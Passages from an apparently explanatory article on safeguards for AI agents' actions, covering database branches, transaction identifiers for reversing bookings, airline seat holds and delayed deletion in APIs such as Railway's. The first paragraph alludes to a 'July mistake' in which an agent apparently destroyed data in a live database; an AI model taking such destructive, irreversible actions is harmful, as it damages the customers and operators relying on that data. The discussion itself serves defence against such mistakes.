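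A database branch is a copy that shares its data with the original until one of them changes, so creating it takes little time or space even for a large database. An agent can delete every table in its branch without affecting customers. A branch would have made the July mistake harmless only if the agent had received the branch's address and no credentials for the original. Merging the branch back is harder, because customers keep placing orders in the original while the agent works on its copy. Actions outside the database, such as sending an email or delivering a parcel, can't be branched.

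The transaction identifier would help a runtime find everything it has to reverse, including bookings that an airline's own systems made on the runtime's behalf, but it would not make a non-refundable ticket refundable or ensure that two services commit together.

Providers have reasons to hesitate, especially over holds. If four agents each hold a seat on five flights and then choose one, they take 20 seats off sale to make four bookings. Free holds also let customers wait and keep the seat only if the price goes up. An airline can limit both problems by making holds short or charging for them, but a short hold may expire while an agent waits for a manager's approval. Mraz and colleagues list this as an open question.

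A provider that promises to reverse an operation may also have to pay if the reversal fails, a duty it avoids by promising nothing. Delayed deletion means storing data that the customer has asked to remove, which costs money and can conflict with a request for immediate erasure. A new delay may disrupt older software. Abdelwahab explains that deployment scripts had relied on Railway's API to carry out each request immediately. These obstacles do not always prevent a provider from adding a delay. Railway already had one in its dashboard, and it added the same protection to its API within days of Crane's complaint.
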